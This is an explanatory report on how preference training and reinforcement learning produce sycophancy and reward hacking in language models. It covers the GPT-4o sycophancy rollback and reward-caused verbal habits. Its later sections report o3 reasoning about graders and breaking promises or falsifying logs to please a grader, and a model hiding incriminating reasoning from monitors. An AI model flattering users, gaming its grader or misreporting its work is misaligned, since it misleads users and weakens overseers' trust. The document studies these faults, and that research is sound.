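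A preference for agreement isn't always a fault, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three public datasets endorsed users' claims and whether those claims were valid. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects judgements from five countries.

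The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user made a correct factual claim. But Chatbot Arena voters also favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points when the user made an invalid moral claim, while people in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The bias therefore depends on who judges and what the developers ask them. Rewarding even appropriate agreement is somewhat risky, because a reward model trained on many examples with correct users may learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

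#### When optimization makes it worse

Shapira and colleagues worked out when RLHF turns such a bias into more sycophancy. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the SFT model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Writing β for the KL penalty weight again, the best RLHF policy agrees more often than the SFT model exactly when

average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers > average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers

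Suppose the SFT model agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, and every correcting answer gets 0. The RLHF policy then agrees 40% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 0.5. If the SFT model never agreed, RLHF would have no agreeing answers to amplify.

A reward model can score correction higher than agreement on average and still increase sycophancy, which developers who checked only average rewards would miss. Suppose that correcting answers all score 1, while nine-tenths of agreeing answers score 0 and the rest score 4, for an average of 0.4. With a strong penalty, β = 10, the share of agreeing answers falls from 20% to 19%. With a weaker penalty, β = 1, it rises to 37%, because training favours the few answers that score 4 much more strongly.

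The bias in the reward comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. When the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices, the average reward gap has the same sign as the average log-odds that people prefer agreement. Raters can favour agreement in most pairs without biasing the average reward towards it. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, and correction gets the higher reward on average.

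Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with a user's false belief. They added a false belief, such as "I think the answer is X", to factual questions, then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each and scored them. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made the chosen answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, strengthening whichever tendency the reward favoured.

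Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw the same process during reinforcement learning with AI feedback. They told a language model to reward values such as supportiveness, or their opposites, and trained Llama 3.2 3B on its scores. After 10 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 points more often than those trained on the opposites. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 points. The researchers had chosen 20 values likely to produce this effect. Among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

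#### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = β × log(average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers / average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers)

or zero if this is negative. In the first example the penalty is 1, which cancels the advantage of agreeing and brings agreement back to 20%. In the second example, at β = 1, it is 0.85. They prove that this gives the policy closest to ordinary RLHF's, in KL divergence, among all those that are no more sycophantic than the model before RLHF.

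They haven't tested the penalty in training, although they cite an earlier project that reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling by subtracting a similar term. The method needs a way to detect agreement and recognise false beliefs, and the policy may learn to exploit mistakes in either. The method also doesn't remove any sycophancy the SFT model already had.

### When sycophancy appears in training

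That last limitation matters if most sycophancy comes from earlier stages. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models for sycophancy after each stage of training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The opinion test measures how often it sides with the user's stated view, with 50% being neutral. ELEPHANT measures whether, when giving advice, it flatters users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their assumptions. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

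| Test and model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval, Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval, Tulu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions, Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions, Tulu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
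| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT, Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT, Tulu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Before it, the SFT models already scored at least 92% of what they scored afterward. On the opinion test, that percentage understates the effect of preference training, because a neutral model would score 50%. Tulu 3 went from 34.8 to 42.0 points above neutral, so SFT accounts for only 83% of the total. On the same test, Olmo 3's largest increase came in the last stage, which used verifiable rewards.

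Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. SFT and preference data produced it about equally on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. These counts are hard to compare because a preference pair trains the model on the difference between two answers. In all three model families, the preferred answers showed more of the pattern than the rejected ones.

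Sycophancy may start even earlier. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes work in which OLMo 2 began to follow answers suggested in the prompt within a few billion tokens of pretraining.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reached a different conclusion about one of the same models, finding that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO. The two projects measured sycophancy differently, so both results can be correct, and neither supports a general claim about where sycophancy comes from. The second project also suggests a cause other than raters who like flattery. Training only on pairs that contrast a stronger model's answer with a weaker one's produced more sycophancy than training on the full dataset. If the stronger model is also more sycophantic, DPO can pass on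 that trait along with its abilities.

None of these three models had a preference stage like InstructGPT's, which used PPO against a reward model trained on people's comparisons. Yang and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that SFT can produce sycophantic models, but weaker evidence that human feedback doesn't produce them. The models' SFT data also included many answers from commercial models that had gone through preference training, so some of the sycophancy in the SFT stage may have come from RLHF on those commercial models.

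### Remedies for errors in the reward

#### Limiting how far the policy moves

Gao and colleagues found that the widely used KL penalty raised the learned score a policy reached at a given distance from the SFT model, but not the gold score. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings, and in the image experiments with Flow-GRPO, a penalty protected quality better than early stopping did.

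A limit can also prevent real gains. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty weight, WebGPT answers shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but the model won only 45% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

#### Using several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, for example by taking the average or the lowest. If one model mistakenly gives an answer 5 and two others give it 1, taking the lowest score removes the incentive to exploit the mistake. Aouad and colleagues cite two projects that found ensembles helpful, though the title of one project's paper says that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles can't correct an error that all their members share. If the comparisons favour long answers, every reward model trained on them is likely to favour them too.

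#### Collecting fresh comparisons

New comparisons of the current policy's answers address the cause directly. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If developers refit the reward model k times at equal distances along the way, the final gold reward rises by

β × d × log k

In the illustrative example, a policy at a distance of 12.2 has lost all its gains. With two rounds of comparisons instead of one, its gold reward would be 3.4. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances add up, and it must fail for very large k. Gao and colleagues didn't test it, but Anthropic's experiment with comparisons from successive models is consistent with it. Fresh comparisons from the same raters won't remove a bias in their judgements, such as a preference for answers that agree with them.

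#### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues' method needs no new labels. Partway through training, they refit the reward model to the original comparisons but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight of a pair of answers A and B is

[π(A | x) × π(B | x)] / [π₀(A | x) × π₀(B | x)]

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the SFT model that wrote the answers. In the late-assignment example, the SFT model gives replies A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and RLHF changes these to 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. A comparison of B with C then gets a weight of 2.6, and one of A with B gets 0.35. The reward model becomes more accurate on the replies that now matter, at the expense of those the policy has mostly abandoned.

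The method beat standard PPO and DPO at summarising Reddit posts and on a chatbot task. Its main weakness is that the weights can become extreme as the policy moves away, and then a handful of comparisons determine the result. Developers can flatten the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but less exact. Reweighting also can't supply information about kinds of answers that nobody compared.

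#### Finding the bias before training

Developers can also look for a bias in the reward and remove it. Gaebler and colleagues' editable reward revealed an incentive for sycophancy, and its structure also kept out a bias that the researchers planted. They altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias, and so did the models trained on the answers they selected. The trained models also gave stereotyped film recommendations. With the editable reward, the recommendations changed little. It could penalise treating men and women differently, but it had no term for which of them should benefit, so it could learn little of the stereotype. The researchers haven't tested whether this protection survives reinforcement learning, which would be much more likely to find gaps in the list of criteria.

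#### Asking what is wrong

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that raters should be asked what is wrong with an answer rather than which answer is better. Judging which is better mixes accuracy with tone, detail and other qualities, and agreement with the user can easily stand in for all of them. Asking what is wrong produces separate faults that can be checked, such as a false statement or a contradiction. Sparrow's raters agreed more about specific rules than about harm in general, which supports part of the argument.

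Cheng also claims, too strongly, that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. According to Shapira and colleagues' analysis, a reward learned from comparisons favours correction if raters favour it strongly enough, and people in the Community Alignment data showed almost no overall preference for agreement. Asking raters about faults also doesn't help when they share the user's false belief. Cheng accepts that qualities such as helpfulness and creativity may still need ordinary preference data.

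### Whether SFT avoids these faults

Plain SFT has no learned score to exploit, so the over-optimization curve doesn't apply to it. That advantage disappears once developers use a reward model to choose the examples. Rejection sampling, for example, favours answers the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The planted gender bias reached the final models this way, without any reinforcement learning.

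SFT also copies the faults in its examples. Olmo 3's sycophancy score on the ELEPHANT benchmark rose from 52.9% to 83.9% during SFT, a much larger change than in any later stage. Developers who replace RLHF with SFT on a commercial chatbot's answers may therefore still get much of the sycophancy they hoped to avoid.

SFT tends to reproduce a fault about as often as it appears in the demonstrations, while RLHF can make it much more or less common. If 20% of the demonstrations agree with a user's false belief, SFT teaches the model to agree about 20% of the time. With a reward of 1 for agreeing, 0 for correcting and a KL penalty weight of 0.5, RLHF would raise that rate to 65%. Swapping the rewards would lower it to 3%.

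## Evidence from deployed systems

Released systems show how models trained on human feedback behave when huge numbers of people use them. About 40 people labeled data for InstructGPT, while 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT by April 2025. Their complaints could reveal a fault within days that a trial had missed.

New releases are poor evidence of what caused a change in a model's behaviour, because companies usually change many things between versions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI had made alignment changes at stages from the pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show what any single change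 achieved. Astra was also less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which could make some of its misbehaviour harder to flag. Companies also choose what to publish, and they can keep quiet about a fault found by testers more easily than one users have already noticed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained the failure in a short notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

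OpenAI trained such updates with SFT on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then reinforcement learning with several reward signals. In choosing these signals, it considered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changes to the use of memory.

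Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that an honest answer outscores a flattering one by 1 point, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.4 points towards flattery. The honest answer still leads by 0.2 after any two changes, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 after all three, so testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem.

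Before release, the update went through several kinds of check.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific tests for sycophancy | The release process had none |

OpenAI released the model because of positive signals from users and later called that decision "the wrong call". The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward, because both depended on whether users liked the answers. The expert testers knew the Model Spec well and judged the model partly against it. They came closest to catching the fault, but they worried more about tone and style and never named sycophancy as the problem.

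Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec already had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. But OpenAI had no test of whether the model followed that section, and no policy of holding back a release if it didn't.

#### How OpenAI corrected it

By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

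The correction was quick, but it replaced the faulty model instead of retraining it. The case shows that people can reverse a bad update if they recognise the fault and still have the old version, but not how well new feedback would have removed the sycophancy. Anthropic and Meta attempted correction through new feedback in their repeated rounds.

OpenAI also promised to change its release checks. It would treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes give people's considered judgement more weight relative to their immediate reactions, and most of them affect the decision to release a model rather than the reward used to train it.

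User ratings probably contributed to the flattery, but the evidence is incomplete, and the size of their effect is unknown. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with the same update trained without the ratings, and it had changed other things too. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. The case isn't evidence against reward training as a whole, because OpenAI said that another reward signal had been limiting the flattery.

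### What affirmation does to users

The A/B result raises the wider question of whether people rate an answer higher when it harms them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this in two stages. They first measured how often 11 deployed models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorsed what users had done or planned to do.

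| What users described | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | About 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature | – | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues summarise this by saying that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase, because it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47.

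The human rate in the second row is zero because the researchers chose only posts where Reddit's readers had rejected the action. A language model classified the answers, and the rates exclude those that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. On the advice questions, the typical model gave a clear verdict only 885 times, so the 87% covers fewer than a third of its answers.

#### Three experiments

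The second stage tested the effects on 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit's readers had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They read a reply that either endorsed that person's actions or agreed with the readers. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot affirmed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other did not.

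Participants then rated how right they thought they were, how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and how good the answers were. The table gives the estimated effect of the affirming version in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair | Quality of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
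| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

The affirming answers made people more certain and less willing to make amends, yet people rated these answers higher. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received affirming answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. A warmer tone did not significantly change how people judged the conflict. Participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought an AI had, but it influenced both groups equally.

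The experiments had no neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval. They therefore compared an answer that endorsed someone's actions with one that disapproved, and part of the difference may come from the disapproval. They also measured intentions right after one exchange, so they don't show whether anyone later failed to repair a friendship.

Cheng and colleagues didn't compare training methods, so the prevalence figures can't show whether RLHF or SFT made the models so affirming. The ratings are more relevant to human feedback, because a reward model trained on participants' quality scores would have learned to favour the answers that left people less willing to apologise. Careful raters would not remove this problem if they were the same people whose actions the answer had endorsed, though someone outside the dispute might judge better.

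The results also cast doubt on one of OpenAI's remedies. After the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. But participants who had received affirming answers were about 13% more willing to return to the same source for advice. If a company measures long-term satisfaction by how often users come back, it could still end up rewarding affirming answers.

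### A verbal habit traced to one reward

Rewards other than user ratings can also go wrong. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of how the company traced the pattern to its source.

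The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose, whose system prompt included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of ChatGPT's other responses.

The prompt could explain some of that, so OpenAI also examined the training. For the same tasks, it compared outputs that contained the creature words with outputs that didn't. It found that the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. Nobody had intended to reward mentions of goblins, but the reward favoured a playful style, and creature metaphors were one way to produce it.

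OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI suggests that SFT then reinforced the habit, because reinforcement learning produced outputs that mentioned more creatures, and some of those outputs became SFT examples that made the model more likely to write the same words. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

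The reward seems to have first produced the behavior, and later models could then learn it by imitation, just as a model can learn sycophancy through SFT on another model's answers.

OpenAI took longer to correct this problem than it had with GPT-4o. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added a prompt instruction to avoid the words.

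OpenAI's account is good evidence that people can find and remove a specific bad incentive. This was easier because the trait consisted of a few odd words that a computer could count. Flattery or unwarranted confidence would be much harder to search for. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a model scored the Nerdy style, so the case is evidence about training on rewards for style but may not be evidence about human feedback.

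### The mix of training signals in late 2026

In a December 2026 lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert says developers combine supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards over many rounds. A reward model or a language model acting as a judge can score the model's new answers.

DeepSeek alternated SFT and reinforcement learning to train R1, released in January 2025. It first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone and used it to seed reasoning behaviour in the main model. R1 then went through SFT on worked reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, SFT on answers selected from its own output, and a final stage of reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that DeepSeek V4 and several other models use a newer recipe, in which developers first train a specialist model for each subject. The final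 model then writes its own answers and learns from the specialist models' feedback on them. It therefore trains on fresh samples, as in reinforcement learning, while imitating the specialists, as in SFT.

#### More computation and a smaller share for people

Reinforcement learning's share of computing has grown very quickly. Reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek R1, and more than 1.7 times as many for Beam, a model that Reflection AI released in October 2026. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning make up 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024.

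The amount of human judgement can't have grown at the same rate. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 were a large collection by the standards of 2023, but Beam's training involved more than 100 million attempts at tasks. If a person spent one minute judging each attempt, the work would take about 1.7 million hours, or more than 800 years of full-time work. Automatic checks and model judges must therefore supply most of the individual scores in a run like Beam's.

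The official documents don't quantify the human contribution to training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for European regulators, lists several sources to which people contribute. OpenAI may train on ChatGPT and Codex conversations, depending on users' settings, and it worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real office work. That data could serve as SFT examples or reinforcement learning tasks, but the summary doesn't specify which, or say how many preference comparisons were used.

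The same summary lists synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, along with examples from specialised models for instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety. OpenAI had found the goblin habit in two of those models. It now filters out creature words, but an unnoticed trait could pass from one generation to the next in the same way. Anthropic also lists synthetic data among the sources for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

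#### Who sets the standards

People assign few of the scores themselves, but they still decide what should score well. They make that decision at a different point for each kind of signal.

| Signal | What gives the score | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Users, contractors or experts, often through a reward model | The individual choices, and the guidance for making them |
| AI feedback | A language model | The judge's instructions, and whether its verdicts are good enough |
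| Written principles | A person or model that applies them | The wording, and what to do when principles conflict |
| Verifiable rewards | A program | Which tasks and tests to include |

These signals overlap. A written principle produces no score until a person or a model applies it, and a model that does so may have learned from human comparisons. OpenAI's description of its 2025 training shows that the final behaviour depended heavily on the choice of reward signals and their relative weights, as well as on individual ratings. OpenAI employees choose those weights, and in April 2025 they got the combination wrong.

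In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was its first model to criticise the rule in Claude's constitution that requires models to obey certain hard constraints even when they consider them unethical, though people still decide whether that rule stands. Anthropic also still uses paid workers, and its system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model and its safety tests, has a section on crowd workers.

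People thus do little of the scoring but strongly influence its standards. This makes some corrections easier, because changing one instruction to a model judge can alter millions of scores. It also makes a mistake in that instruction more harmful, and fewer people see the individual answers where the mistake shows.

### Models that act on what the grader rewards

As automatic scoring grows, a model may learn to work out what the grader rewards. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI found that models wrote more about how they might be graded or monitored as capability-focused reinforcement learning went on. During part of the training of o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning didn't explain the trend,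 which also appeared in tasks where reasoning length stayed roughly constant.

Later training didn't consistently remove this reasoning about grading. In a test with an impossible programming task, its rate fell only from 62.1% at the end of the capability training to 58.3% in the released model. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, the rate fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or merely to stop writing its thoughts about grading.

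#### Changing what the model believes

A model may reason about a grader without acting on that reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested behaviour directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

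Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = (rate of breaking the promise when the grader wants the task finished) − (rate when the grader wants honesty)

A copy from late in o3's capability training broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. The gap was smaller for an early copy, which broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

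Setting two authorities against each other matters because a model given documents about only the grader might have followed its preference on the assumption that the developers shared it. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, with documents that set the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training relative to all three, while the gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

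To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, each to please a different target: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified the right target, but on three of four sets of tasks the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

#### Human feedback or reinforcement learning in general

These results concern reinforcement learning in general, since the experiment involved no human raters. The training run was meant to improve capabilities, and the invented documents described an automatic code grader. The o3 copies came from before safety training, so the 87% figure doesn't describe the released product.

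The same thing could happen with a reward learned from human feedback. Højmark and colleagues count a reward model as a grader, and suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most aware of what earns reward in conversation. Their tests covered programming and falsifying reports, not ordinary conversation. A comparable experiment on human feedback would change what a chat model believes its raters like and test whether it still tells users the truth.

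The results also don't show that SFT avoids the problem. The o3 experiment had no matching model trained by SFT alone, and the researchers built the version that followed the grader by fine-tuning a model on examples of that behaviour. SFT can therefore teach a model to follow the grader if the examples show it doing so. The o3 run shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen the tendency even when nobody has deliberately put it in the examples.
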